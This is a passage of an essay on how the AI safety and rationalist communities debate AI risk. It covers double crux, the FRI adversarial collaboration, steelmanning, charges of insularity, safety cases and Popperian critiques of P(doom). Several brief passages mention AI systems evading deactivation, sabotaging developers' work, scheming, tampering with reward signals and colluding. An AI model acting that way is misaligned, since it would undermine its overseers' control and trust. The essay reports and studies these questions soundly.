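2. **Make it definite.** They settle on whether, by 2030, a system trained by ordinary methods will keep pursuing an unintended aim across many kinds of task, even after its developers have tried to train the aim out.
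3. **Look for a shared crux.** Nadia thinks a system can imitate people in training without sharing the motives behind their behaviour, and may then act differently in new situations. Owen thinks a system that learns from human writing will pick up human values. Both opinions seem to depend on whether good behaviour in training carries over to situations unlike it.
4. **Check the crux.** Each imagines being wrong about it and notices whether their opinion changes. Owen pictures a system going wrong in a new situation and finds that he would still expect engineers to correct it.
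5. **Repeat.** Owen's real crux is closer to whether engineers can correct such a system, so they start again from there.

Without the fourth step, Nadia might have relied on an experiment that Lauro Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. They trained a program to play a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the end of the level. This shows that good behaviour in training may not carry over to new situations, at least in a simple system. Owen could accept that result without changing his opinion.

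Sabien's version for CFAR's handbook lists Aumann's theorem among its underlying ideas and describes its status as "preliminary/tentative". A commenter on *Double crux* suspected that the crux itself might contribute little, and the method might work mainly by giving people something to do besides trying to win. Settling that would require comparing the method with ordinary friendly conversation. Another reader asked what happens when two people differ about what counts as evidence. Their cruxes would lead them back to that difference, and the method has no further step for resolving it.

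### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

Kahneman introduced the term *adversarial collaboration* for a project in which opponents work together to resolve their dispute, as *There should be a public adversarial collaboration on AI x-risk* notes. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one on AI in April and May 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger et al., 2024) reports the results. The sceptical group consisted of nine superforecasters and two specialists who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned group consisted of 11 AI safety researchers and general researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of them.

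Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum and in one-to-one video calls, most of which had a moderator. In the calls, each participant had to summarise the other's view and then look for cruxes. They were forecasting an "existential catastrophe" by 2100, which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

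The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. But three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4's release, a reason unrelated to the sceptics' arguments.

Simple misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain why the participants changed their minds so little. In a final survey, they listed the best arguments on each side, and each group's account of the other side's arguments largely matched what that side had written. This resembles an ideological Turing test, although the organisers judged the match themselves and some participants still felt misunderstood.

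The organisers and participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. For a typical pair, learning the answer would narrow the gap between their estimates by roughly 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

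Two participants, whom the report calls Flint and Riley, show how a promising crux can disappoint.

| | Chance METR finds these abilities | Risk now | Risk if it does | Risk if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flint (sceptic) | 1% | 1.1% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| Riley (concerned) | 55% | 30% | 35% | 24% |

If METR finds nothing, Riley and Flint move from 29 points apart to 23. If it finds these abilities, they end up 34 points apart, because Riley becomes more worried and Flint hardly reacts. By CFAR's definition this isn't a double crux, since neither result would lead either of them to adopt the other's opinion.

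Among the questions that would be settled by 2030, each group's most informative one was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic's estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1% to 1% if the typical superforecaster's estimate of extinction from AI reached 5%. It wouldn't change if three of five named alignment researchers halved their estimates. Participants also disagreed about what the same evidence would mean. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070, ten of them would become more worried about AI and eight would become less worried, some because they thought such growth would show that people could control powerful AI.

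The groups were closer about the distant future. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental work. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that within the next thousand years AI would cause human extinction, halve the population or make human life very bad. But the sceptics' median forecast for when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the concerned group's was 2045. The sceptics tended to think that many things had to go wrong for humanity to die out, while the concerned group thought that many things had to go right for it to survive. This is the disagreement behind the multiple-stage fallacy, and eight weeks of discussion didn't resolve it.

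The study was small and had no control group, and some of the answers were unstable. Participants considered a scenario in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe in that scenario was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent about an hour. The 5% figure for METR's evaluation is therefore only a rough estimate.

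Discussion may also have changed little because it supplied little new evidence, since nobody can yet check what AI will have done by 2100. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations and found that about 34% reported some change of belief, 24% reported none, and 41% gave complicated answers. Arguments can change minds when there are facts to cite. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes earlier research in which an AI's replies, tailored to each person's reasons, produced a large and lasting fall in belief in conspiracy theories.

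### Yudkowsky, Ngo and Christiano

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of long written conversations about AI risk. The participants knew the subject well and used many of the same terms, which should have made agreement easier than it was for FRI's groups.

Yudkowsky told Ngo that an AI able to protect the world from other dangerous AIs would have to search for plans that work in the real world, and that powerful searches of this kind are dangerous in themselves. Ngo thought AI might do valuable scientific work, perhaps including safety research, before it became good at pursuing large goals of its own. When Yudkowsky appealed to a deep theory of planning, Ngo wanted to know what it had predicted in advance. Yudkowsky thought the necessary understanding came from working through many examples and was hard to pass on in a chat.

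Yudkowsky later discussed the subject of his 2008 debate with Hanson with Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher. Christiano expected a fairly gradual change, in which the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled in one. Yudkowsky expected much less warning. They had trouble finding something to bet on because their theories led to similar predictions about the next few years.

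They did find one question, whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Christiano proposed giving Yudkowsky one bit of credit for a success, a likelihood ratio of two. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, which by that measure counts modestly in Yudkowsky's favour. But both had thought the result unlikely, and it is weak evidence about how suddenly AI will transform the economy.

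These conversations show each person's reasoning in far more depth than FRI's quick forecasts do. They are less useful for measuring persuasion, because nobody systematically recorded the participants' credences before and after. In both projects, people trying to settle a question about AI ended up arguing about when to trust a theory that hasn't yet been tested.

### Answering a view nobody holds

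Ngo could tell Yudkowsky on the spot when he had been misunderstood, but an absent critic can't correct a steelman. Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, calls steelmanning "a useful niche skill" in *ITT-passing and civility are good; "charity" is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), but doesn't want it to be standard in arguments. He would rather people learn about the subject itself, stay civil and try to pass the ideological Turing test. The person who builds a steelman decides what counts as strong, and the arguments that seem strongest to them are often the ones that fit what they already believe. They can then refute or even accept the steelman without having dealt with the opponent's view.

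Steelmanning is most likely to misrepresent critics who start from different premises, as many AI ethics researchers do. Suppose one says that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI companies are doing now. A safety researcher might steelman this as the claim that AGI is a long way off, so present harms should come first, and reply with a forecast that AGI will arrive soon. But the critic may instead think that describing AI as an agent with its own goals hides the responsibility of the companies that build it, and a forecast doesn't address that objection. Offering someone a better justification for their view can also sound condescending, since it implies that their own was poor.

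*On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* reverses Bensinger's ranking. A commenter on Bensinger's post gave a good reason to do so. When one philosophy paper criticises another, the reader mainly wants to know which conclusions are correct. If the original argument fails but a similar one works, a critic who ignores the better argument leaves the question open. In a published case for or against AI risk, too, the truth of the conclusion matters more than what the writer had in mind.

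Passing the test may also be a step towards steelmanning, since a commenter on *On the Contrary* asked how anyone could strengthen ideas they didn't understand. Few people seem to choose deliberately between the two. One commenter on *In favor of steelmanning*, who teaches undergraduates to read charitably, had almost never done so in a conversation, and suggested thinking of charity as a virtue instead of a technique.

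Sabien and Bensinger later wrote longer lists of rules for good discussion. *"Rationalist Discourse" Is Like "Physicist Motors"* accepts most of their advice but argues that the real basics are the principles that explain why rules help, such as what makes something evidence. On that view, a steelman can be evidence about whether a conclusion is true, but not about what a critic believes. Rapoport's rules keep these two questions separate by requiring that the opponent recognise their view in the restatement before the criticism begins. Anyone who then thinks of a better argument for the opponent's side can offer it as their own.

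## How the habits spread, and the charge of insularity

Double crux and Rapoport's rules work best when both people know them. Most people who know them learned them from a small set of blogs, books, courses and groups with overlapping membership. That made the habits easy to pass on, but critics say it also meant the community was checking its own work.

### From fan fiction to research grants

Many readers first met the habits in a story. Between 2010 and 2015 Yudkowsky serialised an online novel, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, whose hero has grown up reading science. In an early chapter, Harry tells Hermione that the numbers 2, 4, 6 follow a secret rule and lets her test other sets of three. She tries only sets that fit her first guess, hears "yes" each time and announces the wrong rule. The real rule is that the three numbers must be in increasing order. The psychologist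 Peter Wason used the same puzzle in 1960 to study how people test their ideas.

According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent researchers credit the novel and Yudkowsky's essays with helping to bring them into AI safety. These accounts come from people who stayed in the field, so they can't show how the novel affects a typical reader. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker run by effective altruists, paid $28,000 to give copies of the novel to winners of mathematics olympiads.

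CFAR taught the habits directly in workshops, and forum members reinforced them by upvoting posts that showed them. On LessWrong, a vote from a member with a high score counts for more than a newcomer's, so new members can see which ways of arguing the established ones approve of. Votes also influence later votes. In an experiment on a different site, reported in 2013, Lev Muchnik and colleagues gave randomly chosen comments a single fake upvote, which raised their final scores by about 25% on average. LessWrong's readers may be less influenced by earlier votes, but a high score there is still weak evidence that an argument is good.

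Under the same pressure, people can learn to imitate a habit without acquiring it. *The Seeker's Game*, a set of vignettes about the Bay Area community, describes a man called Adrian who thinks by free association and likes parables. His approach doesn't fit LessWrong's norms, so he feels pressure to hide how he develops his ideas. If others do the same, a post with tidy premises and stated credences may not show how its writer reached the conclusion.

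Effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to help others, spread the habits to people who had never read the blogs. Its student groups and its career-advice charity, 80,000 Hours, encourage people to choose a cause by estimating how much good they could do there, and steer many towards AI. *Now What?*, a post about recruiting for AI safety, mocks one common motive as a "pyramid scheme argument", in which anyone who brings in two people like themselves doubles their impact. The post accepts that recruiting helps, but points out that if everyone did it, nobody would do the research. Yudkowsky's plan to produce rationalists first had the same problem.

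Prize money also reinforced the habits, because critics of the case for AI risk had to argue in probabilities to compete seriously for it. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, published its credences about AI, including a 15% chance that, if people developed AGI by 2070, humanity would lose control of it and go extinct or lose most of its potential. The fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that substantially changed its credences. The fund collapsed along with Bankman-Fried's exchange before judging the entries, and Open Philanthropy ran a smaller contest of the same kind in 2023.

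### The study by Ahmed and colleagues

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher in information studies, and four colleagues published an ethnographic study of this community in 2024. They asked how its social, intellectual and organisational practices keep it going. They first traced how effective altruism, research on existential risk and AI safety came together. Then they examined four sites where members produce and pass on what they regard as knowledge:

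- web forums and career advice
- forecasts about AI
- AI safety research papers
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues open with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and follows forum debates about AI. She then takes a job at a company that builds language models, and in her spare time reads safety papers shared on the same forums. Eventually she realises that the community that influenced her choices also shapes how companies, universities and governments think about AI. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the four sites reinforce one another, since each supplies the others with people and ideas.

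The study explains how someone could pick up a whole way of thinking without deciding to. But it deliberately excludes other communities, so it can't show that AI safety is more closed than other young fields. It also didn't test whether forecasting or competing for prizes makes people reason better or worse. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study in describing a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking. Members hold jobs in companies, universities and policy organisations, where they have the opportunity to influence decisions, but showing how often they succeed would require tracing particular decisions. According to Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, Ahmed's group has also been studying the daily work of alignment researchers, which could let the group observe the habits more directly.

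### Probabilities in company documents and safety cases

AI companies have adopted some of the habits. According to its 2023 system card for GPT-4, OpenAI recruited forecasters, chosen for their records in forecasting contests, to predict whether releasing the model would speed up competition between AI developers. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the effect, as would publicising the release less. Anthropic asks its Claude models to be "calibrated" in the constitution that sets out the character it wants them to have.

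Neither document proves that the habit came from the blogs. Meteorologists and statisticians were measuring calibration decades earlier, and Tetlock's tournaments made records from forecasting contests respectable. Companies also still express some of their most important judgments in words, without the odds that Sherman Kent wanted attached to such estimates. In a 2025 report on whether its own models might sabotage its work, Anthropic called the risk "very low" without giving a probability.

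Some researchers want to go further and put numbers on safety arguments. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2024 researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute and elsewhere published a template for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in part of such an argument, which had seven components that all had to hold.

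They used two methods. The first treats the components as independent and multiplies the confidence in each, c, to get the confidence in the conclusion:

c⁷ = 0.95, so c ≈ 0.993

The second adds up the doubts about the components, and works even if they aren't independent:

7 × (1 − c) = 0.05, so c ≈ 0.993

Either way, 95% confidence in the conclusion requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. If a reader were only 90% confident in each, the first method would give 48%, and the second would guarantee only 30%. A complete safety case has many more than seven components, and each one lowers confidence in safety, just as each premise in Carlsmith's argument lowered the estimated probability of catastrophe.

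Barrett and colleagues point out that a different structure, in which independent arguments support the same claim, might help. If two such arguments each establish the claim and a reader is 90% confident in each, the chance that both fail is only 1%, so confidence in the claim is at least 99%. In practice the arguments often share a weakness, such as relying on the same test of the model.

The component probabilities still have to be estimated. Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts give estimates and revise them after seeing one another's reasons, and used language models as the experts. Other people can repeat the procedure and inspect the reasoning, but the models may make the same mistake every time. Barrett and colleagues concluded that credible numbers are hard to produce, but that trying to produce them improves the argument by showing which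 doubts matter most. They also want outsiders to look for flaws, because developers have blind spots about their own systems. Their framework, Assurance 2.0, comes from safety engineering, another example of the community's habits resembling those of an older profession.

### Trust in place of outside review

Transformer's main criticism is that AI safety researchers built their own system for training, funding and publishing, and lost the checks that academia provides. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on transformative AI. Donors with similar views pay for several of the programmes that train new researchers. Funders, researchers and company staff often live and work in the same few places, so a reviewer may be a friend of the researcher or depend on the same donor. The article discloses that Coefficient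 Giving is also Transformer's main funder, so the criticism is hard to dismiss as hostility from outside.

People in AI safety also use trust to decide who gets a hearing. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective site linked to LessWrong, people must earn "significant trust" from existing members. Posting good work on LessWrong is one way to do this, but having a job in alignment isn't enough. Alex Altair, who had been vetting applicants for a research team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew. Relying on trust saves time, but it favors people who already share the group's vocabulary.

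Shared jargon has a similar effect. Terms like "inside view" and "crux" can save insiders a paragraph of explanation, but outsiders may not recognise an idea they already know by another name, and insiders may not know that the older name exists. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods because they don't engage with mainstream venues. In a 2023 post on LessWrong, the AI professor David Krueger wrote that researchers outside academia had told him they didn't publish in those venues because they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, or were too busy and didn't want to.

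A group at Britain's AI Security Institute gave a more specific warning in 2025. It compared research on "scheming", in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers wanted their animals to succeed, and read too much into signs that were often copied from a trainer. The group noted that the same small, tight-knit set of authors had written most of the papers reporting scheming, and that people worried about dangerous AI may be too ready to see it. Those authors probably know more about confirmation bias than most scientists do, but knowing about a bias is rarely enough to correct it.

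Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, tried to measure how alignment researchers check their claims. Navaie examined ten papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an outside attempt to break its central result. With no successes in ten, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is:

1.96² / (10 + 1.96²) = 27.8%

So even if the ten papers are typical, more than a quarter of papers might include such a check. Navaie also coded the papers alone, and describes the result as a pilot for a study of at least 30 papers with two coders. The measure misses replications done after a paper is published, since the paper can't cite them. The sample included no papers from other parts of AI, where Navaie says independent replication is also uncommon. The pilot supports the claim that alignment papers lack outside checks, but not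 that the community's insularity is to blame.

In the pilot, nine of the ten papers substantively discussed their limitations or remaining risks, which fits a culture that values admitting doubt. But when Navaie applied a more demanding standard to eight papers, they scored near zero in every area on keeping structured records of uncertainty and on quantifying the remaining risk. People who readily state a P(doom) in conversation may belong to a field whose papers rarely include an estimate of how likely their conclusions are to be wrong. However, many alignment researchers have no connection to the rationalist community, so the habit of stating probabilities may not have reached them.

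Navaie's remedies would be familiar to readers of LessWrong. They include regular calibration checks, prediction markets, rewards for finding flaws and a running list of uncertainties. But Navaie would also require an independent team to try to disprove any major safety claim before others rely on it.

### Criticism from AI ethics

Researchers in AI ethics, who study harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of workers, have criticised the community's values as well as its methods. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, the rationalist community, effective altruism and longtermism. In a 2024 paper, they argue that the drive to build AGI is rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that eugenicists' discriminatory attitudes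 remain widespread among those pursuing AGI. They say AGI developers harm marginalised groups and concentrate power while using the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

This claim is about where a set of values came from and whom they serve, so even if all of it is true, it doesn't show that stating credences worsens predictions or that an advanced AI would be easy to control. It also groups together people who want opposite things. *aog's Shortform* distinguishes a cluster around MIRI and LessWrong that wants to pause or stop AI development from one that works on technical safety methods and includes Redwood Research, METR and Anthropic. The first cluster largely agrees with Gebru and Torres that companies shouldn't be building AGI.

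Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on history, so even someone who rejects everything they say about eugenics would have to answer it. They urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, because engineers can then develop safety procedures for each task, whereas nobody can list everything a general system might do. Navaie similarly argues that no finite set of tests can establish the failure rate of a system with practically unlimited inputs and outputs.

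The two fields also disagree about what counts as safety. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) observe that many safety researchers define their field as preventing harm from AI but treat work on bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. They argue that the field should follow its own definition. Its boundaries affect who reads whom, how researchers judge one another's work, and whom governments consult as experts.

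In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. Some subjects appeared almost entirely in one field. Ethics papers examined people's ability to challenge automated decisions and the use of algorithms to manage workers, while safety papers covered outsiders tampering with an AI system's reward signal and AI systems colluding with one another. Researchers in both fields worried about opaque models, unreliable benchmarks and weak governance. The two fields' language has grown more similar, mainly because safety papers have moved towards ethics papers, though AI writing tools may account for some of the recent change. One person classified all the papers, and the safety set excluded blog posts, where the rationalist community publishes much of its work.

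Safety and ethics researchers share subjects but haven't worked together much. Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analyses 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and reports that 83.1% of co-authorship ties join two safety researchers or two ethics researchers. This figure overstates the divide. The paper's percentages are consistent only if the calculation leaves out every tie to an author whose work touched both safety and ethics, and such authors made up 51% of the sample.

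Roytburg and Miller's data show who works with whom, but not how anyone reasons. The data are also evidence against blaming the rationalist habits for the divide. Of the ties involving safety researchers, 73.5% were to other safety researchers. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was nearly as high, at 68.2%, although they mostly don't share the habits.

### Fast forums and slow journals

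Defenders of the community say academia gave it little choice. Krueger told Transformer that until recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to how you feel about someone trying to recruit you to a religion. Exceptions included Bostrom at Oxford and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who founded a centre for AI safety at Berkeley in 2016. This history explains why the community built its own venues, but it is a weaker reason to rely on them now that, according to Saphra, AI safety is a "super, super hot topic" in universities.

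Speed is a better reason to use forums instead of academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Forum exchanges can be much faster. In the summer of 2025, titotal published a critique of the *AI 2027* model, and the forecasters corrected parts of the model that same summer. Academic review is also less careful than its reputation suggests, since overworked reviewers in computer science increasingly pass papers to ChatGPT.

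titotal found those errors by studying the forecasters' equations and code, which anyone could do. Outsiders often can't check a safety claim about a company's unreleased model that way, because they have no access to it. However good a forum discussion is, it can't replace an independent team that repeats the experiment.

Outside reviewers also have their own interests. The studies by Ahmed's group and by Gebru and Torres appeared in the same special issue of *First Monday*. Hendrix (2024) interviewed its editors in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, and they think a small group of industrialists limits what mainstream computer science publications can print. If they are right, moving safety research into those publications would expose it to different pressures.

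A close-knit group may also be good for new ideas. aog argues that people who share an intellectual framework can develop thoughts that would sound strange to anyone else. AI safety began that way. This supports letting such groups propose ideas, but people who don't already find those ideas plausible still need to test them.

The community has also invited criticism. In 2022 effective altruists ran a contest with $100,000 in prizes for the best critiques of their movement. The interviewer for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked participants what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. Participants were supposed to answer from their own "inside view" rather than defer to others, so even this request for criticism used the community's vocabulary.

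*Against EA Community Received Wisdom*, a post by a doctoral student in AI safety, begins by listing reasons to take the student seriously. The student has read the Sequences and mostly liked them, and gives AI more than a 10% chance of killing everyone. Evidently the student expected readers to discount a critic who couldn't say the same. The post then describes Amazon, where teams reportedly don't have to use the tools other teams build for them, and the builders are encouraged to make tools they can sell to other companies. A safety researcher could apply the same test by asking whether people outside the community, with no reason to be polite, find the work useful.

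## Popperian objections to probabilities for AI risk

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no reliable method yields a probability of AI catastrophe. Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper go further and doubt that such a probability exists. They think asking for a number distracts from the arguments, which are all that anyone can usefully discuss.

### Conjecture and criticism

Popper called his view *critical rationalism*. He held that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, and that evidence never makes a theory probable. People start with a problem, guess at an explanation, look for flaws in it, and end up with a new and usually better problem.

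In the 1840s, for example, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. Urbain Le Verrier conjectured that an unseen planet was pulling on it, and calculated where that planet should be. The search could easily have failed, but in 1846 observers in Berlin found Neptune close to that position. Le Verrier later proposed another unseen planet to explain the oddity in Mercury's orbit. Astronomers searched for decades without finding it, which left them with the better problem of what was wrong with Newton's theory, a problem Einstein later solved.

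A Popperian would say that Newton's theory had survived severe tests before it was refuted, but not that it had been 99% probable. One black swan refutes "all swans are white", but no number of white swans can establish it. Bayesians agree about the black swan, since Bayes' rule reduces credence in a theory to zero when something happens that the theory rules out. They disagree with Popperians about how much the white swans support the claim, if at all.

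The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, brought these ideas to a new audience in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Vaden Masrani, a machine learning researcher, and Ben Chugg, who studies statistics, apply them to AI on their podcast, *Increments*. They object to putting probabilities on beliefs about events that nobody can count, but not to using Bayesian statistics where there are data.

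### Can evidence support a theory?

David Hume pointed out in 1739 that past experience can't guarantee anything about the future. Bayesians accept this but say that experience can still make a prediction more probable. In *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (1983), Karl Popper and the philosopher David Miller claimed to show that it can't. Popper had been producing such proofs for more than fifty years.

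They measured the support that evidence E gives a hypothesis H by the change in its probability, P(H | E) − P(H). The proof then has four steps:

1. H is logically equivalent to two claims taken together, "H or E" and "H or not E".
2. The probabilities of those two claims always add up to P(H) + 1, both before and after anyone learns E. The support for H is therefore the sum of the support for each claim.
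3. "H or E" follows from E, so learning E raises its probability to 1.
4. "H or not E" is false only if E is true and H is false, so its probability starts at 1 − P(E)(1 − P(H | E)). After E, it is true only if H is, so its probability becomes P(H | E). The change is:

P(H | E) − [1 − P(E)(1 − P(H | E))] = −(1 − P(H | E))(1 − P(E))

The support that evidence E gives to "H or not E", where H is a hypothesis, can never be positive. Popper and Miller regarded "H or not E" as the part of H that goes beyond the evidence, because the only consequences it shares with E are logical truths, and adding it to E gives back H. They concluded that evidence never supports anything beyond itself.

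Suppose someone rolls a die, H is "six" and E is "even". Learning that the number is even raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3. The probability of "six or even" rises from 1/2 to 1, and the probability of "six or odd" falls from 2/3 to 1/3. The gain of 1/2 minus the loss of 1/3 is 1/6, which equals the increase in the probability of a six.

Nobody disputes the arithmetic, but most Bayesians deny that "six or odd" contains everything in "six" that goes beyond "even". For example, "at least four" follows from "six" but not from "even", and learning that the roll is even raises its probability from 1/2 to 2/3. It doesn't follow from "six or odd" either, so Popper and Miller's division leaves it out. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument against probabilistic induction* gives this as the main reason philosophers have almost uniformly rejected the division.

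Popper and Miller replied in 1987 that in such examples the hypothesis always shares some consequence with the evidence. "At least four" and "even" both imply that the number isn't 1 or 3. This is true, but it shows only that support requires some logical overlap, a much weaker claim than the one they set out to prove. Their defender Donald Gillies argued that any support E gives to "H or E" must be purely deductive, because "H or E" follows from E. By that reasoning, "even" deductively supports "three", because it raises the probability of "three or even" from 2/3 to 1, although "even" refutes "three".

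The theorem would matter little for AI risk even if Popper and Miller had divided the hypothesis correctly. A gambler who learns that a die has landed on an even number needs to know that the probability of a six is now 1/3, and that figure is the same however the hypothesis is divided. Someone deciding whether to release an AI system likewise needs to know how likely a disaster is.

### Bold theories are improbable

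Popper also argued that scientists shouldn't want probable theories. He thought they should look for theories with a lot of *content*, meaning theories from which a lot follows. The more a theory implies, the more ways it can be false, and so the less probable it is. "It will rain on Monday or it won't" has a probability of 1 and no content. Masrani has said that anyone who wants high probability should fill the textbooks with statements like that.

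Deutsch adds that good explanations are *hard to vary*. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains the seasons, and it also implies that Australia has summer while Europe has winter. Changing the details would spoil the explanation. A story that attributes the seasons to a god's moods is easy to vary, because it could explain any weather.

Bayesians accept that a bolder theory is less probable, by the same arithmetic as in the Linda problem. But they want to know how probable each statement is, including the bold ones, rather than to find probable statements, and Bayes' rule sharply raises a bold theory's odds when a risky prediction succeeds. Suppose a theory predicts a planet in a patch of sky where there was otherwise a 1% chance of finding one. Finding it there multiplies the theory's odds by 100. If the theory had predicted only something that had a 50% chance of happening anyway, success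 would double them.

In a harder example from Chugg, engineers rely on general relativity for satellites, although it conflicts with quantum mechanics and so can't be exactly true. A Bayesian seems to have to give the theory almost no credence and yet trust it with an expensive satellite. The best answer is to assign the credence to the prediction. "The satellite will stay within ten metres of this path" can deserve 99.9% even if the theory is only a good approximation. Wentworth answered Ngo in much the same way about the shape of the Earth.

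A detailed story about how AI defeats humanity is bold in Popper's sense, so it is a good target for criticism. But people deciding how much to spend on precautions need to know how likely the harm is, which they can't learn from a theory's content.

### Prediction and prophecy

Popper's argument about history bears most directly on P(doom). He aimed it at theories of historical destiny, such as Marxism, in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

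1. The growth of knowledge strongly affects the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict by rational methods how knowledge will grow, because anyone who could describe tomorrow's discovery would already have made it.
3. So nobody can predict the course of history.

Deutsch uses the word "prophecy" for attempts to predict what depends on knowledge nobody has yet. Whether AI destroys humanity depends on future discoveries about how to build and control it, so on this view, giving that outcome a probability, or P(doom), is prophecy.

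In his 2020 letter *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*, written to a Bayesian correspondent, Masrani ruled out probabilities only for outcomes that depend on future knowledge, so people can still forecast comets and volcanic eruptions. He and Chugg therefore object to *The Precipice* (2020), in which the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at 1 in 10 from AI and 1 in a million from asteroids. Ord presented his figures as rough, but listing them together makes it easy to forget that the asteroid figure rests on observations and the AI figure on his own judgment.

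Bayesians reply that the second premise is true of the content of a discovery, but not of when it will happen or what it will make possible. In 1975 Gordon Moore predicted that the number of components on a chip would double about every two years. He couldn't have described the inventions this would require, but his forecast held up fairly well for decades. Similarly, Yudkowsky and Christiano could give odds on an AI winning a mathematics gold medal without knowing how anyone would build it.

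Popper's answer to such examples was that a trend is not a law and may stop at any time. Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, and the 2022 tournament's forecasters underestimated AI's progress on benchmarks. These failures are good reasons for wide uncertainty, but they are evidence about how well people forecast discoveries. If Popper's objection depends on that evidence, it no longer rules out such forecasts on grounds of logic.

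Masrani's letter also argues that a single event has no objective probability, because there is nothing to measure. In 2019 Scott Alexander made 37 predictions with 80% confidence, and 31 came true. Masrani thinks we learn from this about Alexander rather than the future, and could have learned the same from a pub quiz. Bayesians like de Finetti would agree that a credence describes a person's information. But if Alexander is usually right about 80% of the time when he says 80%, we have a reason to rely on him for similar questions. The quiz comparison still has some force, because good calibration on geography questions gives little reason to trust someone's forecast of human extinction.

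Popper's argument also counts against confidence that things will go well. In 2024 Masrani put AI doom in the same category as the Rapture and said he didn't expect civilisation to collapse. If the growth of knowledge is unpredictable, he has no better basis for that expectation than a pessimist has for predicting disaster. Deutsch is more careful in his optimism. He holds that people with the right knowledge can solve any problem the laws of nature allow them to solve, but he doesn't promise that they will find that knowledge in time.

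### Deciding without expected utilities

Even someone who rejects probabilities has to decide what to do about AI. Masrani's letter recommends four steps:

1. Invent several possible actions, and argue for why each would turn out well.
2. Criticise each one as severely as possible, and ask other people to do the same.
3. Repeat this for longer if the decision is more important.
4. Choose the action that best survives.

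He argues that maximising expected utility can't be the whole of decision-making. Before calculating, a person has to choose the options, the probabilities and the values. If they made those choices by maximising expected utility, they would need another calculation first, and so on without end. He accepts that evolution could have given people a starting point, and admits that his own method faces a similar regress.

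His best argument is about inventing options. When a friend asked him whether to quit a job, comparing the expected utility of quitting and staying would have missed more useful questions, such as whether the friend could go part-time, take leave or change whatever was wrong with the job. A Bayesian can invent options too, but the formula doesn't include that step.

However, criticism often involves an unstated judgment of probability. Scott Alexander imagined a president who learns that an alien spacecraft is about to land. The president would put the military on alert but not the banana plantations. Alexander took this to mean that the president thinks the aliens are more likely to attack than to ask for bananas. Masrani replied that the president would simply reject the banana plan because it "won't accomplish anything". But nobody knows for certain what the aliens want, so that criticism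 is hard to distinguish from a judgment that the plan is very unlikely to help.

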